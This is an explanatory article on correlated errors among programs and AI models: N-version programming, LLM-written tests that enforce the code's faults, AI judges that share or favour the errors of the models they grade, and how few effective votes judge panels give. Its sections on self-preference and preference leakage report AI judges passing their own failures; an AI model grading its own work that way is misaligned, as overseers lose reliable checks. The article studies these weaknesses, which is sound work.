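Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, with θ = 0.10, and that no program fails on the rest. An average program then fails on one input in 1,000, so if failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one in a million. The actual rate is 0.01 × 0.10², or one in 10,000, which is 100 times that. Once the first program has failed, the chance that the second fails too is 10% instead of 0.1%, because the input must be a hard one. This can happen even if the programmers shared no code, training or ideas.

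Sometimes the difficulty comes from the structure of the task and not from human error, as in an effect that Bishop describes called error masking. Suppose a result is "yes" if any one of several conditions holds. A mistake about one condition affects the result only when all the others are false, which happens on the same inputs in every program. If those inputs are 1% of the total, two unrelated mistakes will coincide about 100 times more often than their visible failure rates predict. The launch problem contains many such conditions, and Bishop suggests that it may be close to a worst case. The tenfold excess that Knight and Leveson found may therefore be larger than the excess on other tasks.

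Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs developed by different methods. If method A has difficulty θ_A(*x*) and method B has difficulty θ_B(*x*), the chance that a program from each fails is

E[θ_Aθ_B] = E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs are hard for both methods, but it can also be negative. In the example above, if a different 1% of inputs were hard for method B, the two programs would never fail together, which is better than independence. Bishop reports a case from a nuclear-reactor protection project. Two programs had faults in similar functions, but one fault could only turn a 0 into a 1 and the other could only do the reverse, so one program was always right when the other was wrong.

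To benefit from this, a team must choose a second method that tends to fail on different inputs from the first. Hiring a second author isn't enough to ensure that.

### Coding agents repeat the experiment

AI coding agents have made it easy to produce many versions of a program. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave Knight and Leveson's original specification to agents built on 23 language models and had each write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 admission tests. The researchers then ran these 48 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a new reference program.

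| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number predicted by independence | about 126 | 115 |

The agents' programs were better on average, but they did not fail independently either. Joint failures were 3.7 times as common as expected under independence (429 against 115.36). Changing the programming language did not help much. Each language had 419 inputs on which two or more programs failed, while the numbers expected under independence were 24 for Python, five for Rust and three for Pascal. Twenty-one programs failed at least once, and in 121 of the 210 possible pairs of these programs, both failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of these 121 pairs combined programs from different agent systems.

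The main cause was a mistake in two conditions that depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the programs computed the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which can be much smaller if the points form a long, flat triangle. Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared failures to weaknesses in the specification, but this one looks more like an ordinary geometry error. A smaller group of failures did come from an ambiguity about how to compare angles. The reference program used one reading and some of the agents' programs used another, so which programs counted as failures depended on the oracle's interpretation.

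Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took each group's majority result. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one program that failed on 10,469 inputs and accounted for over half of all the failures. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting could not remove the shared mistake, because two programs that choose the wrong circle outvote the third. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

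That experiment used one small task. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered 224 programming-contest problems, 12 models and five languages. Among programs that passed basic tests, an average of 66% of pairs per problem had failures that overlapped significantly more than chance would predict. On edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, the figure was 72%. The baseline for chance assumes that all tests of a given kind are equally hard, so some of the overlap comes from the differences in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described. It doesn't necessarily mean that the models learned the same mistakes from similar data.

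A majority vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. The best pairing of models reached 97%, but the strongest model reached 98% on its own, so a team with one clearly better model may gain nothing by adding votes from weaker ones.

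Voting requires a majority of the programs to be correct, but comparing two programs requires only one to be correct, provided that someone investigates each disagreement. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often both programs in a pair fail on the same input. It used thousands of programs that people had submitted to an online contest site years earlier, and programs from 14 language models. For two of the paper's three tasks, the table shows how many times less often a pair fails than a single program.

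| Pair | Task "3n+1", single programs failing on 1 input in 10,000 | Task "Factovisors", single programs failing on 1 input in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two human programs | 168 | 212 |
| Two AI programs | 3,345 | 119 |
| One human and one AI program | 6,342 | 407 |
| Prediction from independence | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Mixed pairs did best on both tasks. On 3n+1, human programs and model programs tended to fail on different inputs. About 43% of human programs failed on a group of 3,725 inputs, compared with only about 2.5% of programs from commercial models. In some selections of programs for this task, mixed pairs did better than independence predicts, as Littlewood and Miller had said was possible. On Factovisors, however, mixed pairs fell short of the prediction by a factor of almost 250. These figures are rough because Almeida and colleagues reached such low failure rates by removing the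 less reliable programs, and a single remaining fault can then dominate the result.

A second program can thus make failures hundreds of times rarer, even when assuming independence would overstate its benefit by a factor of hundreds. Comparing the programs' outputs is therefore a good way to find faults, but agreement between them is poor evidence that very few faults remain.

### Tests that repeat the code's mistakes

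Coding assistants often write both the code and its tests. Developers usually ask for the code first and then ask the same model for tests, so the model has its own code as input when it generates the expected outputs.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured the effect of writing code before tests. They had five models write solutions to tasks from three standard programming benchmarks, each of which supplies a correct solution and a set of tests. From the solutions that gave wrong outputs, they dropped those that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests and chose the hardest remaining fault for each task. The models then wrote new tests for these faulty programs. A test counted as detecting a fault only if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one.

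When a model saw only the task description, its tests detected about 25% of the faults. When it wrote the tests after the faulty code, in the same conversation, they detected about 14%. All five models did worse in the second case, by 8 to 18 percentage points. The model was the same in both conditions, so the difference comes from seeing the code and not from having a common author. The experiment didn't measure how much a different model would have improved on 25%. That figure is low partly because the researchers chose faults that were hard to detect.

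The models seemed to rely on the code even when they also had the description. Tests based on both sources found only about two percentage points more faults than tests based on the code alone. Asking the model to reason step by step, summarise the code first or check its own tests did not close the gap with tests based on the description alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with the self-checking method and 4,374 from the description alone, but the larger set found fewer faults. The tests did run the faulty lines, since nearly all the suites ran over 90% of the code.

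One measurement was how often a test used an input on which the faulty and correct programs behaved differently, regardless of the output the test expected. Tests based on the description were often the least likely to use such an input, yet they detected the most faults. Tests based on the code reached the faults but expected the wrong output. For example, suppose a function should give a discount on orders of 100 euros or more, but the code gives it only above 100. A model that reads the code may well test an order of exactly 100 euros, which is the right input, but give full price as the expected output.

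Such a test also causes trouble when somebody fixes the fault, because it passes on the faulty code and fails on the corrected code. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* calls it a *fault-enforcing* test. Its false-pass rate for that fault is 1 and its true-pass rate is 0, so a pass is evidence that the fault is present.

The study took 145 past changes to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three widely used Python projects, and planted small faults in them that the projects' own tests missed. A language model received the code before and after each faulty change and wrote tests for the changed lines. Depending on the project, 8–17% of its tests enforced the planted fault and only 2.4–4.8% revealed it. Most of the others gave the same result on the faulty and correct code. After several later changes to the projects, 83–91% of the tests that had enforced a fault still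 did. The faults were artificial, so the rates for real bugs may differ.

In practice, a team would see an even smaller share of fault-revealing tests, because the researchers kept some failing tests in order to count them. Most test generators accept a test only if it passes on the current code, and they repair or discard any test that fails, so they can never accept a test that reveals a fault in that code. The result is circularity through selection, because tests are chosen for passing on the code and then used as evidence that the code is correct.

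### Getting the expected result from somewhere else

The simplest remedy is to write the tests before the code, or at least in a fresh conversation that contains only the specification. Konstantinou and colleagues found that this helped even when they deliberately made the task description vague. It takes almost no extra effort, but it doesn't prevent misunderstandings that the model would have had anyway. If the model reads "within 30 days" as excluding the thirtieth day, it may make that mistake in both the code and the tests. Teams can also change the acceptance rule so that a person reviews tests that fail on the current code before the generator deletes them, since only those tests could have found a fault in that code.

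*Metamorphic testing* needs no expected output, because it checks relations between runs, such as the rule that eᵃ × e⁻ᵃ = 1. The faults it can detect depend on the relation. For example, moving all three points the same distance in the same direction should not change whether they fit inside a circle. The agents' faulty programs would pass every test of this relation, because it holds for the wrong circle as well as the right one.

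A better relation is that if three points fit inside a circle, they must still fit after one of them moves to a point inside their triangle. Suppose the points are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1.5), and the circle has a radius of 1.1. The circle through all three points has a radius of about 1.08, so both a correct program and a faulty one return "yes". If the third point moves down to (1, 0.1), the points still fit, but the circle through them now has a radius of about 5, so the faulty program returns "no" and violates the relation. The tester doesn't need to calculate the right circle, but does need to think of a relation that the faulty program violates. If a model derives its relations from the faulty code, it may produce only those that the code already satisfies.

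Testers can compare a new program's outputs with those of a trusted program for the same task, if one exists. This is common when a team rewrites slow code to make it faster or translates it into another language. Bishop reports that in the reactor-protection project, comparing three separately written programs found 31 of 33 known faults. In two other experiments, comparison found from less than half to two-thirds of the faults, though it did as well as the alternatives. The difference may be partly due to procedure, since the reactor team investigated every disagreement, while the others counted a fault as found only if the majority was right.

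The reactor team also compared the newly corrected versions with a set of final programs that it had regarded as perfect, and found a fault that all the "perfect" programs shared. They had all passed the same incorrect acceptance test.

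## How often do AI judges repeat the mistakes of the models they grade?

AI judges repeat the mistakes of the models they grade far more often than they would if their errors were independent, and accurate models share the most errors. When a judge accepts a wrong answer, it is usually because the judge would get the question wrong itself, regardless of which model wrote the answer. Judges may also prefer their own writing, but this effect is typically smaller and varies between judges. They can also favour models trained on their outputs, sometimes strongly.

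### Wrong answers that coincide

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They used answers from two public leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions. On Helm, the average across pairs of models was 60%. Random choices would match a third of the time, because each question has three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong options, the average was 42%, against 13% for random choices.

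Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed because some wrong options are more plausible than others, and models tend to favour certain positions in the list. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a stricter baseline that shuffles each model's wrong answers among the questions, which preserves its preference for certain positions. In one comparison, GPT-4.1 and a Claude model had missed only 12 questions in common, too few to show that their wrong answers matched more often than this baseline predicts. Mistakes in the answer key also inflate the overlap, because two models that both give the right answer then appear to share an error.

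These problems can't easily explain why some pairs overlap much more than others. On the Hugging Face data, models from the same company matched 6.6 percentage points more often, and models with the same base architecture 7.6 points more often. More accurate models also matched more often, even after controlling for these links. On Helm, Kim and colleagues' regression predicts a match rate about 13 points above average for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two, so anyone choosing one to check the other would have had no warning of the overlap.

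### A judge that treats its own answers as the key

Kim and colleagues then tested how these overlaps affect grades. They used each company's most accurate model on Helm as a judge, with its multiple-choice answers as the answer key. They marked another model's answer correct if it matched the judge's.

Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right and grades a weaker model that gets 60 right. The judge is also right on 55 of those 60, so it passes 55 correct answers. It is wrong on 15 of the 40 questions that the weaker model gets wrong, and on nine of those 15 it gives the same wrong answer. It passes those nine too, so the model scores 64% instead of 60%.

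Now suppose the same judge grades a stronger model that gets 90 out of 100 right. The judge agrees with the model on 77 of those 90 and on four of the model's ten mistakes, so the model scores 81%, nine points too low. A perfect model would score 80%, because every mistake the judge made would count against it.

Each of the real judges followed this pattern, overstating the accuracy of models weaker than itself and understating that of stronger ones. Some inflated scores even more for models from their own company. A judge used this way can never show that a new model is more accurate than the judge, so it is a poor test of progress among the most capable models.

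These judges received no explanations, so a persuasive or familiar writing style could not have influenced them. The experiment therefore isolates errors that the judge shares with the model it grades. It may overstate the problem for judges that receive full solutions, since a good argument could change their verdicts.

### Similar models get higher grades

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied judges that do read written answers. They first needed a measure of similarity that doesn't simply reward accuracy, because two good models will agree on most questions just by being right. Their measure, called CAPA, is

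κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

Here *c*_obs is the observed agreement, the chance that the two models pick the same option, calculated from the probabilities they assign to each option. The expected agreement, *c*_exp, is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A κ of 0 means the two models agree no more often than independent models would, and a κ of 1 means they agree completely.

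For example, suppose two models are each 80% accurate on four-option questions. If they were independent, they would both be right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so *c*_exp is about 0.653. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, κ is 0.147/0.347, or about 0.42.

Nine judges then graded 39 models' free-form answers to 8,707 difficult questions without an answer key. Goel and colleagues used multiple-choice answers to the same questions to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The correlation between a judge's scores and its similarity to the graded models averaged 0.84. Much of this correlation reflected accuracy, since more accurate models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble good judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65 and still statistically significant for all nine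 judges.

In one case, Qwen2.5-72B graded Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct. On the multiple-choice version, however, Llama scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

Goel and colleagues also found that the mistakes of leading models became more similar as the models became more capable, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' result. A more capable judge's mistakes are therefore more likely to be ones that the graded model makes too, though its grades need not get worse overall, because it makes fewer mistakes. The grading experiment doesn't show whether the judges favoured similar models for their beliefs or for their writing style.

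Tests from 2026 suggest that newer models still make many of the same errors. *FinGREAT* (2026) had 44 models classify 483 human-labelled passages from financial documents. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, the two most accurate proprietary models, each failed on 35 passages, and 27 of these were the same. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared only two or three. Some of the passages may be ambiguous, and the two models may have given different wrong labels. All 44 models failed on only two passages, so for nearly every mistake, at least one other model could have caught it.

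Forecasting results are weaker evidence, though they look even more striking. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome. Because the outcome is the same for every model, two forecasters who answered "50%" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief.

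Two models can disagree often and still make many of the same mistakes. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that pairs of models answered 16% to 76% of MMLU-Pro questions differently, and that even models of similar accuracy often disagreed. In the worked example above, the judge and the weaker model disagree on 36 of 100 questions, but the judge marks nine of the weaker model's 40 mistakes as correct.

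Choosing a judge from another family may also help less than expected. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from a model's internal activations whether it treats a claim as true. The correlation between two probes' errors was 0.26 when their models came from different families and 0.36 when they came from the same family. But the share of false claims that both probes accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within a family (9.8%), and with another type of probe it was slightly higher. That share depended at least as much on the models' separate error rates as on the correlation between their errors.

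### Some self-preference is deserved

Researchers often report that a judge prefers its own answers to those of other models. This *self-preference* isn't necessarily a bias, because a strong model's answers may be better. Researchers can check whether they are by using questions with objective answers.

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others on mathematics, factual questions and programming. They showed each pair in both orders because order affects judges' choices. To separate merit from bias, they used the cases in which exactly one answer was correct.

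The strongest judges were usually right when they preferred their own answers in these cases. On mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-72B was right 97% of the time and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was right 95% of the time. On the factual and programming questions, the figures were 81% to 89%. Models that were better at solving the problems were also better at judging the answers.

But when Qwen2.5-72B's own mathematics answer was wrong and the other answer was right, it still preferred its own 86% of the time. Both findings can hold because its own answer was seldom the wrong one. Suppose that in 1,000 comparisons where only one answer is right, the model's own answer is right in 960 and wrong in 40. If it prefers its own answer in all 960 and in 34 of the 40, then 97% of its self-preference is justified, but it misses 85% of its own errors, which is the more important figure for a test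 oracle.

### Would the judge accept the same mistake from another model?

A judge that prefers its own wrong answer may be favouring its own work, or it may be unable to solve the problem. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They took questions the judge had answered wrongly and measured how likely it was to vote for its own answer over a better one. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured again. Any preference for the wrong answer that remains after the swap can't be self-preference, because the judge's own answer is no longer in the comparison.

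Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control. Llama-3.1-8B voted for its own wrong answers to factual questions 35.5% of the time, and for other models' wrong answers almost exactly as often. Qwen2.5-72B did prefer its own wrong answers, voting for them 62% of the time and for those of other models about 43% of the time. The overall findings were similar when Roytburg and colleagues used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, which suggests that it matters little which model wrote a wrong answer if the judge gave the same one.

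This mostly rules out favouritism by the judges, but a judge that chooses a wrong answer over a right one 43% of the time is still an unreliable oracle.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found larger self-preference effects when judges checked outputs against a list of yes-or-no criteria. Some criteria were instructions that a program could verify, such as "no commas", and others were hidden tests for code. They compared how often each judge wrongly passed its own failures with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. On the coding tests, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely, and Qwen3-235B was no more likely. On the simpler instructions, only two of the 12 judges were more likely to pass their own failures by a statistically significant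 margin.

GPT-5's 20-fold ratio is probably relative to a low base rate, since 97% of its verdicts on the coding tests were correct. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how hard they were for all 12 judges to grade, the ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. That control does not account for difficulties specific to GPT-5, such as misreading a problem both when writing the code and when grading it. The ratio is therefore good evidence against letting GPT-5 grade its own code, but weaker evidence that GPT-5 favours code because it wrote it.

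On a benchmark of medical conversations, where the criteria are subjective, GPT-5 gave itself about four extra points out of 100. The reference was a majority vote of five other models, because no human verdicts were available.

Other tests of recent judges give mixed results:

- *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges with human preferences and subtracted the excess that six unrelated judges showed for the same model. GPT-5 overrated its relative GPT-4o-mini by 5.3 points, and Claude Sonnet 4 overrated Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 7.6.
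- *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) checked GPT-5.4's verdicts on AI agents' use of software tools against a program. Overall, GPT-5.4 overstated its own accuracy by 1.2 points, well within the range of its errors for other models. But on whether the steps came in the right order, it overstated its own accuracy by 17.2 points and no other model's by more than 0.8.
- *GAUGE* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored Claude agents higher than GPT-5.5 did, by 0.75 points more on a seven-point scale than it did for other agents. The comparison can't show which of the two judges was biased, and they ranked the agents in nearly the same order.

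AI judges can also be biased against their own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 judges on pairs of answers of equal quality. Eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down.

### A shared taste in writing

Some apparent self-preference is a preference for a style that many models share. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed an experiment in which five models chose between a person's and a model's description of the same product, paper or film. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. After allowing for how attractive each writer's text was to every model, the extra preference for a model's own text was about two percentage points and not statistically significant.

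The design could probably have detected a premium only if it was about 3.4 points or larger, so a smaller one may exist. The five models all date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin discloses that he runs a company with a business interest in the question. His conclusion still matters for choosing a judge, because judges from different companies may favor the same kinds of answers.

He also summarises an experiment from *Beyond the Surface* (2025), in which rewriting both answers in the same style reduced measured self-preference by a third to a half. Style therefore explains an important part of the effect, but the rest must have another cause.

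### Judges that supplied the training data

In cases of descent, the graded model learned from answers written by the judge or a related model. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this makes the judge favour its student. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a small model, Mistral-7B, on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge contests between the students. They repeated the experiment with Qwen-2.5-14B as the student.

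The *preference leakage score* measures how much each judge favours its own student compared with the other judge. If GPT-4o gives its student 60% of the wins and Gemini gives that same student 40%, GPT-4o's figure is 20% higher than the average of 50%. The score averages this excess across the two judges, so it would be 20% if Gemini favoured its own student by the same amount.

For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. It fell as the relation between the judge and the source of the training data became more distant:

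| Relation of the judge to the model that wrote the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The effect did not appear with every pair of judges. With GPT-4o and Llama, the score was close to zero for both student models. Both judges could still have been unfair, because the score measures only how they differ. It would also be close to zero if both overrated the same student by the same amount.

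Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 more directly, using comparisons that people had already judged. Each comparison included an answer from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs. GPT-4 wrongly chose that model's answer 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly chose the other answer.

The judges favoured their students' answers even though they could identify them only about as well as by guessing. A small classifier trained for the purpose could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the students' training had left detectable traces. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. This favouritism thus depends partly on style, but it is a separate problem from self-preference, because the judge didn't write the answers it is grading.

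Leakage was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. It grew steadily with the share of the training data that came from the judge, and there was no threshold below which it disappeared. Since most developers don't disclose their training data, a team may be unable to tell whether its judge was used to train the system under test.

### Specialised judges make the same errors

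*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether a judge built in a different way makes different mistakes. It compared two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on 5,003 judgments that had human labels. A decision model reads an output and a set of criteria, then returns a probability for each permitted grade without writing any text.

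Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven datasets that used graded scales. The language models gave the same wrong grade in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). For the Decider's most confident errors, the rate was 86.5%. If the errors were independent, the expected rates would be 50.3% and 47.9%. These baselines are high because they account for each language model's general severity, using the rate at which it gives that same wrong grade to other outputs with the same criterion and human label. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated nearly as many of the errors.

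An "error" here is a disagreement with the human label, and the human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. On a set of essays by language learners, 36% of the human labels were in the top two levels, while Jev and the three language models put no more than 4.2% there. If the raters made allowances for learners that the criteria didn't mention, the judges may have applied the criteria correctly and still made the same "errors". The raters also disagreed with one another on 62 of the 72 confident Jev errors that had several ratings.

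Rao and Callison-Burch regard this explanation as exploratory, and it doesn't fit every result. In one of its modes, the Decider matched the essay labels about as often as the human raters matched one another, although it had read the same criteria. Shared training is another possible cause. The Decider's training code uses labels from a GPT-5.6 model closely related to one of the three judges, and Jev's developers do not disclose its training data. Giving the same criteria to people who had not learned the raters' conventions would help separate these causes. If those people made the same "errors", the criteria would be at fault, and changing the judge would not fix the problem.

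## Does a panel of different models restore independence?

A panel of different models restores only a small part of the independence that its size suggests. In one test, nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent votes. A panel usually beats its average member because it cancels errors specific to individual judges, but errors that all the members share remain and can't be detected from their scores alone.

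### Why more judges should help

The argument for panels dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem about majority votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists its two assumptions, that each voter is right more than half the time (competence) and that voters err independently (independence). Under these assumptions, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows, and with very many voters it is almost certain to be right.

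Suppose each judge chooses the right one of two answers 68% of the time. A majority of three such judges is right 76% of the time, a majority of nine 87%, and a majority of 25 about 97%. With three possible answers, nine judges do better, at about 95%, because the wrong votes are split between two answers.

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to AI judges, using a panel of three small models from different companies to compare answers with a reference answer. The panel agreed with human graders better than GPT-4 did on all three question sets, at less than a seventh of the cost. On harder questions, its errors also varied less across the graded models than any single judge's did, as one would expect if averaging cancels each judge's bias towards particular models.

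### Counting effective votes

How much a panel gains depends on the average correlation between its members' errors, φ. If two judges err on exactly the same items, φ is 1, and if their errors are independent, it is 0. When *k* judges each have error variance σ², the variance of their average error is σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)φ)/*k*. For *n* independent judges it would be σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of votes*:

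*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

The statistician Leslie Kish used this formula for surveys in 1965. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, it gives 9/4.128, or about 2.2. As *k* grows, the result approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6 here.

| Judges | Effective votes when φ = 0.391 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| 18 | 2.35 |
| No limit | 2.56 |

The ninth judge adds much less than the second, and doubling the panel from nine to 18 adds less than a fifth of an independent vote. Halving φ would help far more, raising the total for nine judges to about 3.5 independent votes.

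Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, applies the formula to committees of any kind and warns that a panel's scores can look steadier than a single evaluator's while remaining almost as biased. If twelve evaluators have biases correlated at 0.9, they remove bias only as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would, but averaging their scores still cuts the random variation from one judgment to the next to 0.29 of a single evaluator's.

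### Nine judges from seven families

The value of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified 1,000 sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

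Kohli simulated a panel of judges who voted independently but had the same error rates as the real judges at three levels of difficulty. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real one. Kohli repeated the comparison on two other datasets with 100 human labels per item, and on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
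|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than independence would predict. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of them, while independent judges would have been right on more than 99.9%. Disagreement was still a useful warning, since accuracy fell to 63.1% on the other 681 items. A team that sent every split vote to a person would catch about 250 of the panel's 280 errors, but it would have to check two-thirds of the items and would still miss the 29 errors on which all nine judges agreed.

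Some of these "errors" are debatable. On 51 items, all nine judges differed from the human majority, and 36 of these came from the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most. But ambiguity is only part of the explanation, because the effective number was only 2.67 even on items where at least 80% of people chose the same label.

Judges that have nothing in common can also make correlated errors because some items are harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for programs. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, the average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so difficulty seems to explain little of the correlation. However, Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, so an item that is easy for people but hard for every language model would still look like evidence of dependence between the models. Correlated errors are a problem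 for anyone relying on the panel's verdicts, whatever causes them.

Human annotators had a higher effective number, between 4.0 and 5.8 depending on the dataset, but this probably overstates their independence. Kohli drew ten labels per item at random from the pooled human answers, so the figures miss any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes. The human majority also defined the right answer, so a mistake that most people made counted as correct. The figures are reasonable evidence that people vary more than these models do, but not that ten people would cast four to six independent votes about the truth.

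### The average judge and the best judge

Kohli's result is compatible with that of Verga and colleagues because a panel can beat its average member without beating its best one. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, and the panel scored 4.5 points above that average but only 0.2 points above the best judge. Verga and colleagues' panel also beat the average of its three members on every question set, but it was only slightly better than the best member on two sets and slightly worse on the third. Its large lead was over GPT-4, which was not on the panel and did much better after the researchers told it not to "overthink".

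Later studies also found that the best member of a panel is hard to beat. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) reports that majority votes among three models rarely beat the best member, even though the other two always correctly answered some questions that the best one missed. Rao and Callison-Burch took the median grade of several judges on seven datasets, and the median was not clearly more accurate than the best single judge on any of them.

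The problem is partly that weak members outvote strong ones. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, formed all 455 possible trios from 15 models. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, the majority vote scored on average about 10 points below the trio's best member. But when the models were about equally accurate, three different models scored 2.7 points higher than three answers sampled from the single best model.

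Identifying the best judge requires ground truth. When nobody knows which judge is best, a panel is still sensible because it protects against choosing a bad one, though it gives a somewhat worse result than the best judge would have.

### Would more judges or more families help?

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on the same three kinds of human-labelled data and found 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes, no more than Kohli's panel of nine. If the aim is to reproduce how human opinion divides on each item, rather than just match the majority, the same 32 judges are worth 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen human labels.

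Using several model families does not help much either. In Kohli's panel, each of the three pairs of judges with the most correlated errors combined models from two different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of judges to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

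Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families. Pairing probes from different families lowered the correlation of their errors but hardly changed the share of false claims that both probes accepted.

The share of false claims that two models both accept is the sum of the overlap expected from independent errors and the extra overlap from correlation. In a comparison limited to one type of probe and to families with several models, the extra overlap was 4.9% of false claims for pairs from the same family and 3.8% for pairs from different families. The overlap expected from independent errors depends only on the two models' accuracy, and it stayed at about 5%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a model's family is a poor guide to which mistakes a particular pair will share. Accuracy had a larger effect than family. When probes and written answers labeled claims true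 at the same rate, two probes both accepted 9.1% of false claims and two models' written answers both accepted 13.3%, almost entirely because the probes made fewer errors.

Choosing panel members by their measured errors works better than choosing them by brand. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them. The best replacements raised panel accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and made the members' errors 25–56% more diverse on the paper's measure. The removed judges ranked in the top six for accuracy, and their replacements ranked 15th or lower. Removing near-duplicates therefore mattered more than keeping the most accurate judges, but identifying the near-duplicates required human labels.

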